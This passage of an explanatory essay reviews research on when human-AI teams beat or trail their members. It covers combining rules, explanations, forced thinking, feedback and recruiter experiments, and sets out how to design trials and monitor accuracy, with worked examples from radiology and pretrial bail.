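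The data also don't settle how well people noticed the overlap. One method estimates their awareness at 0.3 and the other at 1, though both reject the idea that people ignored it completely. ChatBench thus supports the claim that a strong AI can outperform a team whose members make too little use of it, but it doesn't test whether a better AI can make a team worse. Evidence for that would have to come from studies in which the person and the AI look at the same material, as in the case of the radiologists who seemed to treat the AI's reading of an X-ray as entirely new information.

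### Why no simple rule for combining answers is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule such as averaging the two probabilities or going with whichever party is more confident is guaranteed to avoid these problems, even if both parties are perfectly calibrated.

Their theorem concerns fixed rules that take only the two probabilities and return yes or no. A rule is reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than synergy. Under the theorem, every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when the other is completely certain. Any rule that really combines the two will therefore do worse than both on some set of cases.

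The proof works by building such a set, and its recipe gives a small example with 18 cases:

| Cases | Truth | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 6 | Yes | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| 2 | No | 75% | 33% | 54% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 6 | Yes | 75% | 100% | 88% |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives yes a 33% chance in three cases, one of which is a yes, and a 75% chance in eight cases, six of which are. Each gives 100% in the other seven cases, which are all yes. Alone, each gets 15 of the 18 right. The average of their probabilities is above 50% in every case, so the averaging rule always answers yes and gets only 14 right. Following the more confident party gives the same answers, so it also gets 14 right.

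The problem is the four cases where one party gives 33% and the other 75%. The AI's prediction of 75% is right on average over the eight cases where it makes it, but the correct answer is no in both of those where the person gives 33%. Calibration measures each party's predictions separately, so it doesn't show what tends to be true when the two disagree in a particular way.

The first of two ways to avoid this problem is for the person to decide every case but defer to the AI whenever it is 100% confident. She then gets 16 right, one more than either party alone. Peng and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. A confidence of 95% would not be enough for a guarantee, because predictions made at that level could be wrong in exactly the cases where the other party disagrees.

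The other way to avoid the theorem's limit is to learn from joint records. Anyone who had kept track of past cases in this example would know that the combination of 33% and 75% means no, and would get all 18 right. The theorem does not cover rules that use such records to send cases to a person or an AI, including rules trained for this purpose, or rules that look at the case itself. Peng and colleagues add that majority voting has guarantees when the voters' errors are independent, but nobody can assume independence for a person and an AI that learned from similar sources.

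The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not predict how often averaging fails in practice. A person in the model by Kong and colleagues also follows a fixed rule, and with even odds she never does worse than the weaker party. That guarantee depends on the model's assumptions about evidence, which a hospital cannot check from two calibrated probabilities. The theorem also makes it harder to blame every loss on human bias, since even flawless reasoning cannot rule out a loss when a person knows only how confident she and the AI are.

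### What the models leave out

Both results concern choices between two answers. The exam questions in ChatBench had four options, which Kong and colleagues reduced to right and wrong. Their formula fits the data only roughly, implying that GPT-4o would be right 84% of the time when it was actually right 88.4% of the time. Peng and colleagues leave open whether their theorem holds for more than two answers. They also note that the theorem depends on measuring accuracy by counting right answers. If the score is instead the squared error of a probability, the average of the two predictions can never do worse than the less accurate party's predictions.

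The bell curves in the overlap model suit evidence made up of many small pieces. They fit less well when one fact can settle the question, such as a biopsy result or a document that proves a claim false. If an AI finds such a fact, the person may be able to verify it at once and ignore everything else the AI told her, so the overlap in the rest of their evidence hardly matters.

In the model, the person's trust and her awareness of the overlap also stay the same from case to case, even when a better AI arrives. Amin and colleagues say full automation is unavoidable as AI improves, but only on the assumption that people do not get better at using it. They leave learning to future research.

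Finally, the AI in these models reports its evidence once, as a single number, and the person cannot reply. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proves related limits on combining answers by confidence, but excludes discussions in which the parties arrive at an answer that neither had before. A person talking to a chatbot can ask what its answer is based on. If the reply is accurate, she can learn which evidence is new to her and stop counting the rest twice.

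## Whether people can learn or be prompted to use advice well

In most experiments, explanations of an AI's answers have made people more willing to accept whatever it recommends, although seeing the reasons could in principle help people reject answers that rest on bad ones. Some other remedies, such as making people wait or giving them sources to check, help them catch errors. But a remedy that makes people more cautious can also lead them to reject good advice, and then the team may gain nothing.

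### Explanations and displayed confidence

Early studies of explanations mostly used an AI so much better than people that copying it was the best strategy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* instead used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. Participants with the AI saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%.

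The teams achieved synergy on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve on the simpler display. The displayed confidence may not be the reason for the synergy either, because every group that saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence. Participants in the review tasks also learned after each answer whether they were right, and they could earn an extra bonus only by beating the AI's score.

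The researchers also tried showing people arguments for two different answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, which helps only if they can then find the right answer themselves, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Language models produce more fluent explanations, but these have much the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictitious chatbot. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

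In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three points because people followed an AI that was right more often than they were, but at roughly 65% it was still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

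In the same experiment, some participants also saw the two assessments behind the AI's recommendation, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications. When the assessments agreed, participants who saw them followed correct advice more often (80% instead of 71%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25% instead of 37.5%). Agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that its accuracy was 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so people may have counted one source as two. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made no difference.

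Telling people how reliable the AI is has mixed results. Research cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* found that people rely less on wrong answers that begin with words such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the exact phrasing. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, about half the participants learned how accurate the AI was overall and how often it was right for each age group. They revised their estimates in the same basic pattern as participants who didn't have this information. People can use a single accuracy figure to judge how much to trust an AI on average, but not to decide which of its answers to reject.

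### Making people think before they accept

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a person's first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such interruptions could make people examine an AI's explanations instead of accepting them by habit.

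In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. Results for these three forced-thinking designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a simple delay.

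| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced thinking more than tripled accuracy on the meals where the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on them than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so accuracy on the meals where the AI was right must have fallen. The figures imply a fall from about 72% to 67%.

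The next table compares this result with the effect of explanations on the used-car task, in errors per 100 decisions. Both AIs were right in 75% of cases.

| Remedy | Wrong advice accepted | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations to car prices | 15 → 16 | 23 → 19 |
| Adding forced thinking to meal explanations | 16 → 12 | 21 → 25 |

Explanations mainly reduced the rejection of good advice. Forced thinking prevented four errors of one kind and caused four of the other. (With the meals, another seven errors per hundred came from people who rejected the wrong ingredient and then chose a different wrong one.)

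Forced thinking made people much less likely to accept wrong advice and only slightly less likely to accept right advice. But right advice was three times as common, so rejecting it slightly more often cancelled out the benefit. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right half the time, forced thinking would add about seven right answers per hundred. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would result in two or three fewer. A hospital that keeps using forced thinking after upgrading its AI could therefore lower its team's accuracy.

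People can get closer to the AI's score by trusting it more, as in the invented strong-AI team, but to beat it, they need to judge better which advice to follow. In the meal experiment, people with AI help scored 18 or 19 points below the AI at picking the ingredient, with or without forced thinking.

### Giving people something to check

Sources may work better than explanations because people can use them to check an answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A remedy should do both, and explanations did not. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. However, Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people rarely clicked on sources, and research showing that AI search engines often give sources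 that do not support their claims.

Researchers have applied the same idea to medical images by retrieving comparison cases. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. In some cases, they saw the AI's diagnosis next to four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as showing the disease it named. This was meant to help them notice when the new X-ray did not match.

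| Help | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and highlighted areas of the X-ray | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% |

The comparison images did not help physicians catch the AI's errors. The paper reports 70% overall accuracy with these images, but that figure covers only the cases where the AI was right. Accuracy across all cases, including the third where the AI was wrong, was about 55%, compared with 52% when physicians saw only the AI's diagnosis and 67% for the AI by itself. The three-point gain could easily be due to chance, because each physician saw only three cases with each kind of help.

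The images may have failed because they all illustrated the AI's suggestion. A physician who doubts that an X-ray shows pneumonia could learn more by also seeing examples of the most likely alternative diagnosis. The cases the AI got wrong were also hard for physicians without help, so some physicians may have lacked the knowledge to use the comparison.

### What feedback teaches

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions always to argue for the right answer, and others always to argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one only 21%. Without feedback, they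 followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

Feedback therefore taught people which chatbot to trust, but did much less to help them recognise a false argument. Across the four experiments, chatbots arguing for the truth had an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their own answer. A user who learns that an assistant is usually right may become more likely to accept its occasional mistakes.

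Trust was high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In the experiment that compared chatbots with human advisers, with feedback in both cases, people followed the chatbots' advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65% of the time. In many jobs, people do not find out whether they were right, so they may never correct that initial trust.

### Recruiters with a better AI

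People may also check a reliable AI less carefully, as Cachon warned. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow the AI or work to find the right answer. A more accurate AI gives her less reason to do the work, so the team's accuracy can fall. The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, which strongly favours an AI that keeps people working.

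Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates who were good at mathematics. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, using the AI for eight, and then judged the other 32 without feedback. The table gives the main estimates for those 32.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
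|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | | 53% | 74% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI worked more carefully, but the one-point difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They did better on a second score that also counted how confident recruiters were, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those without any AI, so the better AI did not make them noticeably less careful.

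The economist's phrase "falling asleep" also describes the errors poorly. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), a critique of the experiment, Jason Collins points out that recruiters with the better AI were about 74% accurate, while the AI alone was 85% accurate. They overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations, and the accuracy figures imply that about 18 of those overrides were wrong. They would have done better to pay no attention and accept every recommendation. Recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong, and who had been told so, still followed only 85% of its recommendations.

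Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua described the two AIs differently. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording could have affected how hard they worked, apart from any effect of the accuracy figures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for giving workers a worse AI, although it suggests that people adjust their effort to how good they think the AI is.

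### Who gains from advice

A person needs to judge her own accuracy as well as the AI's. Caplin and colleagues studied this with the same age-guessing task. Martin, one of the co-authors, describes their framework as the "ABCs" of working with AI. *Ability* is how often a person is right without help. *Beliefs* are the probabilities she gives, which show how confident she is. *Calibration* measures how well her confidence matches her ability:

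calibration = −|average confidence − average accuracy|

The best possible score is 0. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, but one is 70% confident on average and the other 90%. Their scores are 0 and −0.20. If an AI that is right 80% of the time contradicts them, the first has reason to switch, while the second will probably keep her answer because she thinks she is more reliable than the AI.

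Caplin and colleagues found that less able people gained more from the AI and that, among equally able people, the better calibrated gained more. The same pattern appeared weakly among radiologists. Calibration may help explain why some people use advice better, but good calibration alone, whether in a person or in an AI's confidence scores, does not show which answers to change.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested whether improving people's calibration helps them use an AI that is right 75% of the time. Participants who received calibration training more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final answers were more accurate than both the AI's and their own first answers, while the comparison group did not beat the AI. Part of the difference arose before anyone saw the AI's advice, because the trained group's first answers were already 78% accurate. The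 training may have improved people's own judgement as well as their use of the AI.

Using AI may also make people worse at judging their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about three points higher with AI help but overestimated their performance by about four points. Practice with an AI could therefore weaken the self-knowledge people need to use it well, unless they regularly find out how well they did.

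### After the first session

The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from single sessions. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, the recruiters worked for an hour, and the chatbot users had five conversations. Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better, but their gain over unaided recruiters barely changed, from 3.3 points in the first half of the main task to 3.1 in the second. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received advice continuously became less willing to accept it over time.

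It is unclear whether people would tolerate forced thinking for months. Buçinca and colleagues found that workers rated designs that forced them to think as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not like or trust them significantly less, and preferred them to working without AI. However, people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an employer who chooses software by user ratings may pick a design that lets more errors through.

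Forced thinking also did not help everyone equally. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The improvement in getting both the ingredient and its replacement right was significant only in the first group.

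A 30-second delay on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. Deciding before seeing the advice also takes time, and it can make people cling to their first answer, as the readers of knee and prostate scans may have done.

Over longer periods, relying on AI could also weaken the skills people need to catch its errors. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using AI routinely. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of cases before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods differed, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly, so the study does not establish that the doctors lost skill. People who decide before seeing the advice would at least keep practising the unaided task, but none of the experiments with forced thinking lasted long enough to show whether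 that preserves the skill.

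## How to detect a loss in a trial or in daily use

Results from short experiments may not carry over to a real workplace, so an organisation that wants to know whether its own staff do worse with an AI has to measure their performance, first in a trial and then in daily work. The ALLIANCE trial showed that a simple before-and-after comparison can make gains with other causes look like effects of the AI. Average performance can also stay the same while people get worse at catching the AI's errors.

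### Three scores on the same cases

The scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team should all come from the same random sample of real work, with correct answers established independently of the participants and the AI. Each participant handles a randomly assigned set of cases with the AI and a different set without it, so that every case appears in both conditions but nobody sees it twice. The AI also answers every case by itself, with the same information it will have in daily use. This last step takes little effort, yet most of the generative-AI experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected omit it.

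The trial should record the exact advice each person saw. A language model may answer the same question differently on another run, so sorting cases by that second answer would put some in the wrong group.

Shi and colleagues define two useful quantities for matched cases:

opportunity = share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right

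If the team always picked the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI had it, it would beat the AI by the opportunity (the share of cases where only the person is right) and the person by the risk (the share where only the AI is right). The smaller of the two is therefore the most that choosing between their answers could add to the better party's score. If people are almost never right when the AI is wrong, a better interface cannot achieve much synergy by helping them choose between the answers.

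Researchers can calculate both quantities from people's unaided answers and again from their answers with the AI's help, keeping the AI's own answers fixed. Here is an invented example with 100 cases, 75 of which the AI gets right:

| | Person alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the AI's 75 right cases | 60 | 67 |
| Right answers on the AI's 25 wrong cases | 15 | 8 |
| **Right answers in total** | **75** | **75** |
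| Opportunity | 15% | 8% |
| Risk | 15% | 8% |

The person, the AI and the team all score 75%, even though the AI's help changes which cases the person gets right. Of the 25 cases the AI gets wrong, she would have got 15 right alone but now gets only 8. She also makes fewer mistakes where the AI is right, which keeps the total the same. Catching fewer of the AI's errors is a serious loss for someone whose job is to catch them, and it is close to what happened to the raters who had AI help in Shi and colleagues' study.

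### How a trial can mislead

Comparing the team with the better of two measured scores exaggerates losses. Suppose the person and the AI are each right 75% of the time in the long run, and a trial tests them on 100 independent cases. Each score has a standard error of 4.3 points, so one of them will usually come out a few points higher by luck. An analyst who takes the higher score as the baseline is picking the luckier party. If their errors are independent, that score is too high by an average of

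standard error / √π = 4.3 / 1.77 ≈ 2.4 points

A team that is also right 75% of the time would then appear to lose 2.4 points, although it has lost nothing.

With 400 cases the bias falls to 1.2 points. It also shrinks when the person and the AI tend to miss the same cases. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, which would reduce the 2.4 points to about 1.9. The bias nearly disappears when either the person or the AI is clearly better than the other. To avoid the bias, researchers can report the team's difference from the person and from the AI separately, or choose the baseline on one set of cases and score the team on another.

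Small trials also miss real losses. If accuracy is p₁ without the AI and p₂ with it, the number of independent judgements needed in each arm of the trial is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional standards, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's *power*). Detecting a fall from 75% to 72% takes about 3,400 judgements per arm. The ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 physicians diagnosed three cases each, had about 120 per arm. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

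Even 3,400 judgements per arm is too few when each person makes many of them, because a skilled person tends to be right on all her cases, so each extra judgement adds less information. With m judgements per person and a correlation r between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If each person judges 30 cases and r is 0.05, the factor is 2.45, and each arm needs about 8,300 judgements from 277 people. Having everyone work in both conditions removes much of this increase, because each person's skill then affects both scores.

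A trial needs a separate sample size calculation for accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Detecting a fall in that accuracy from 40% to 30% takes about 350 judgements of such cases per arm. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, each arm needs about 3,500 judgements of randomly sampled cases to include that many.

Researchers can save effort by adding extra cases that the AI gets wrong, but then they must weight the results back to the AI's real error rate. For example, AI help might raise accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lower it by 20 when it is wrong. Without weighting, a test where the AI is wrong half the time would show a 5-point loss, even though the same help produces a 7-point gain at work, where the AI is wrong 10% of the time. Weighting still assumes that people treat the AI the same way in both settings, but they may well trust it less in the test after seeing it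 fail repeatedly.

Mistakes in the answer key especially distort this kind of analysis. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate. Suppose the key to a set of yes/no questions is 90% accurate, the AI is also right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI will seem to be wrong on 18% of the questions, but on half of those the AI is right and the key is wrong. People who sensibly accept the AI's answers where the key is wrong will seem to rely on it too much. An independent expert should therefore recheck every case that the trial counts as an AI error.

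When the same person judges the same case with and without the AI, memory of the case and the benefit of a second look can distort the comparison. Leaving at least two weeks between the two judgments, as the chest X-ray experiment did, and randomizing which comes first reduce these effects.

METR's first study showed that users' own estimates of their gains are no substitute for a trial. Researchers should settle the list of tasks before randomly assigning which ones allow AI. Otherwise, participants may hold back the tasks they least want to do without it, as METR's later volunteers did.

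### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

A trial that finds a shortfall does not by itself show what to fix. Guo and colleagues split the team's loss into two parts by comparing its actual score, B, with three scores of a rational chooser:

- R₀ is the score from always following the better party.
- R is the best score for someone who sees the case and both answers.
- Rᵐ is the best score for someone who must follow the AI as often as the real person did, but can choose on which cases.

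The two parts are

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Dividing each loss by R − R₀, the most that good choosing could add, puts different experiments on the same scale. For the invented team with the strong AI, R − R₀ is 10 if we use the perfect chooser in place of the rational one. The 2 and 12 right answers the team lost in these two ways then become losses of 0.2 and 1.2. They add up to more than 1 because the team did worse than the AI alone.

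A perfect chooser relies on hindsight, so using one makes the estimate of R too high. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate. They group similar cases, find whether the human or the machine does better in each group, and check the result on cases they had set aside. The true value of R should lie between the two estimates.

Separating how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it on the right questions can change the diagnosis. In the experiment with law school admission questions, the original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed it too often, but find that this caused very little of the loss. Most came from following it on the wrong questions, so advising people to trust the AI less would have recovered almost nothing.

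In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, R was barely higher than R₀ because people had little information that the AI lacked. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of producing synergy with any interface, and a small pilot could have shown this in advance.

A trial should ask for answers in the same form that people will give at work, because the form can affect how much the AI appears to help. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, both as a probability and as a yes or no. In a re-analysis, Guo and colleagues found that people with the AI did better than unaided people on the probabilities but about equally well on the yes/no answers.

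To calculate the two losses, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the AI. They can ask people for their answers before showing them the advice, but this is a form of forced thinking and may change how people use the advice. For further evidence, Kong and colleagues propose pairing the same workers with two AIs that repeat different amounts of what the workers know. Workers who notice the overlap will give less weight to the more repetitive AI, while those who ignore it will treat both alike.

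### Whether people add information

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still use information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) provides a test for this. The researchers pair cases that are identical, or nearly so, in all the data available to the algorithm. Then they randomly swap the expert's decisions within pairs, count the errors, and repeat this many times. If the expert used only these data, her real decisions should be no more accurate than the shuffled ones. If they are clearly more accurate, she is using information that no algorithm could extract from the data.

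Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whom to hospitalise. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and pulse, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners. In hindsight, about 42% of patients needed to be hospitalised, because they required urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days after being sent home.

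The physicians hospitalised 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right. A rule of hospitalising everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the physicians. Raising the threshold to 7 increased accuracy to 79% but missed 27% of those patients, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of this decision.

The physicians still did well on this test. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, the physicians had hospitalised one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need the hospital. They had hospitalised the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Replacing the physicians with the score would therefore lose information. The result does not show how useful that information is, or whether a physician who sees the score would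 combine it well with what they already know.

The test needs many near-identical cases, which are rare when the data are images or long documents. Pairing cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, but then the test shows only whether people add anything to that AI's predictions. The people's advantage may also disappear if the hospital starts recording what they know, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners.

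Alur and colleagues also assume that the decision does not affect the predicted outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change students' outcomes. It checks whether the advisers' actions are related to students' later results in ways that administrative data cannot explain. This link must exist if advisers use private knowledge to choose whom to help, but it could also appear because the help worked.

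### When the decision determines what anyone can see

A court can learn whether a defendant would commit a crime if released only when the judge releases him. This *selective labels problem* makes the judge's errors hard to count. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trial can still measure how the AI changes the number of errors if the judge sees its recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases.

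Consider an invented trial with 1,000 arrested people in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then offended | 140 | 115 |
| Released without bail, did not offend | 560 | 535 |
| Had to post bail, so nobody knows | 300 | 350 |

Because of the random draw, each group should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released without bail. With the AI, the judge released 25 fewer of them, so she must have required bail unnecessarily from 25 more. Nobody can tell which 25, or how many of the original 300 did not need bail, but the change is enough for the comparison:

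change in cost of errors = (115 − 140) + c × (560 − 535) = −25 + 25c

Here c is the harm of unnecessary bail relative to the harm of releasing someone who then offends. The AI made no difference if the two are equally bad, but it helped if unnecessary bail is half as bad.

The same reasoning works in cancer screening, where biopsies show whether the women radiologists recall have cancer, but not whether the women they clear do. If the two trial groups contain the same number of cancers, each additional cancer found in one group means one fewer missed in that group.

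Comparing people with the AI alone is harder, because no one can observe what would have happened without bail in cases where the judge required it and the AI would not have. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range of possible results, using the assumptions about these defendants that most and least favour the AI. The range is narrower when the judge and the AI agree more often. An organisation can also use this method to evaluate a model built after the trial, by running it on the old cases.

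The method was applied to interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a crime or committing a violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and 75.5% when they had. Seeing it did not significantly change their error rate, overall or for men, women, white or non-white defendants. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the tool, always following its recommendation would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judges did. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

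*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which are similar. The tool changed decisions but not what happened afterwards. Among people with the second-highest risk score for new crime, release without bail fell from 58% to 45%. Yet across all cases, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the court had the tool and 27% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

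Danser and colleagues suspect that the scores did not separate high from low risks well, and that bail deterred only about 5% of defendants. If bail deterred so few, even a perfect tool could hardly have reduced crime through bail decisions. This problem cannot be detected from the error count by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which treats bail as correct for anyone who would have offended without it, even if bail would not have stopped them. A trial should therefore measure outcomes as well as decisions.

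One assumption behind such trials is that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next. A judge who learns from the tool what to look for may apply that in cases she decides without the tool, and the trial will then understate the tool's effect. Assigning whole weeks or whole offices to one condition reduces the problem but requires more cases.

### Monitoring a system in use

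In the Dane County trial, a working court randomly withheld the tool from half of the eligible hearings for two and a half years. The court then extended the tool to all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The summary reporting no effect came out four years later. An organisation should decide beforehand what it will do while it waits for results.

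A smaller random share is enough for permanent monitoring if the organisation handles many cases. Suppose a hospital withholds the AI's advice on 5% of scans. It needs about 1,700 scans without advice, out of 35,000 in total, to detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 72%. That takes about a year at 100 scans a day. The hospital must also establish the right answer for enough of the scans read with advice.

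The hospital should also compare these unaided readings with those from the original trial, because a loss of skill among radiologists would make the AI seem more helpful than it is.

Withholding advice is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. James Greiner, who worked on the Dane County trial, argues in Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science* that courts should rely on randomised trials instead of anecdote, as medicine learned to do. But if the advice improves accuracy by three percentage points, 1,700 unaided decisions will contain about 50 more errors than they would have with it. An independent ethics board should weigh that risk, exclude cases where the advice has proven benefits, and set a rule for stopping early. Outside review is more important because patients and defendants often cannot refuse to take part.

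The people whose judgement the organisation is testing also need protection. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their rating study had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure, although some tasks involved deception and potentially harmful actions.

*Seeded cases* are old or invented cases with known answers that an organisation mixes into the normal work. They are the most direct way to find out whether people still catch the AI's errors, because the organisation can include as many errors as it needs. They also give people a reason to keep checking an AI that is rarely wrong, so the results may overstate how careful people would be without them.

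Each person usually sees too few seeded errors to be rated individually. Someone who catches 12 of 20 has a measured rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so managers should not discipline anyone based on these results. Staff should know that the organisation uses seeded cases, but not which ones they are. The system must stop every seeded case before it leads to a real treatment, payment or arrest, and seeded cases must not delay urgent work.

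Tracking overrides, the decisions in which a person rejects the AI's advice, takes the least effort because most systems already record them. A change in the override rate is a useful warning, but an independent reviewer has to examine a random sample of overrides to find out whether the person or the AI was right. The sample should also include cases where the two agreed, because otherwise nobody looks for the errors they share.

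Results for subgroups matter because an overall gain can hide a loss for some people, as Ferrario and colleagues warn. If accuracy rises by 4 points for 90% of patients and falls by 15 points for the other 10%, the average still rises by 2.1 points. Finding such a loss may require data on race, health or disability, so the organisation should limit who can see that data. It should also choose the main subgroups in advance, because with 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one will look significant by chance even if the AI has no effect.

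### A short procedure

1. Decide which measure matters, how much worse each kind of error is, and how small a loss the trial must be able to detect.
2. Run a pilot in which people and the AI each work alone on the same cases. If either the opportunity or the risk is close to zero, do not expect much synergy from choosing between their answers.
3. Fix the cases, check the answer key, calculate the sample size, and assign the AI's help at random.
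4. Report the team's difference from the person and from the AI separately, with confidence intervals, and split the results by whether the advice was right.
5. If the team does worse than the person alone, withdraw the advice while looking for the cause. If it only trails the AI, compare the reliance and discrimination losses before choosing a remedy.
6. After the launch, withhold advice from a small random share of cases where this is ethical, seed some known errors, and have an independent reviewer check both overrides and agreements.
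7. Repeat the trial, at least on a smaller scale, whenever the AI, the interface or the mix of cases changes substantially.

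## Whether an assistant should hold back its help

An organisation whose people do worse with AI advice can remove the advice, but then it loses the benefit in cases where the advice helped. Selective advice is a compromise in which the person still decides every case but the AI advises on only some of them. The difficulty is choosing which cases should get advice.

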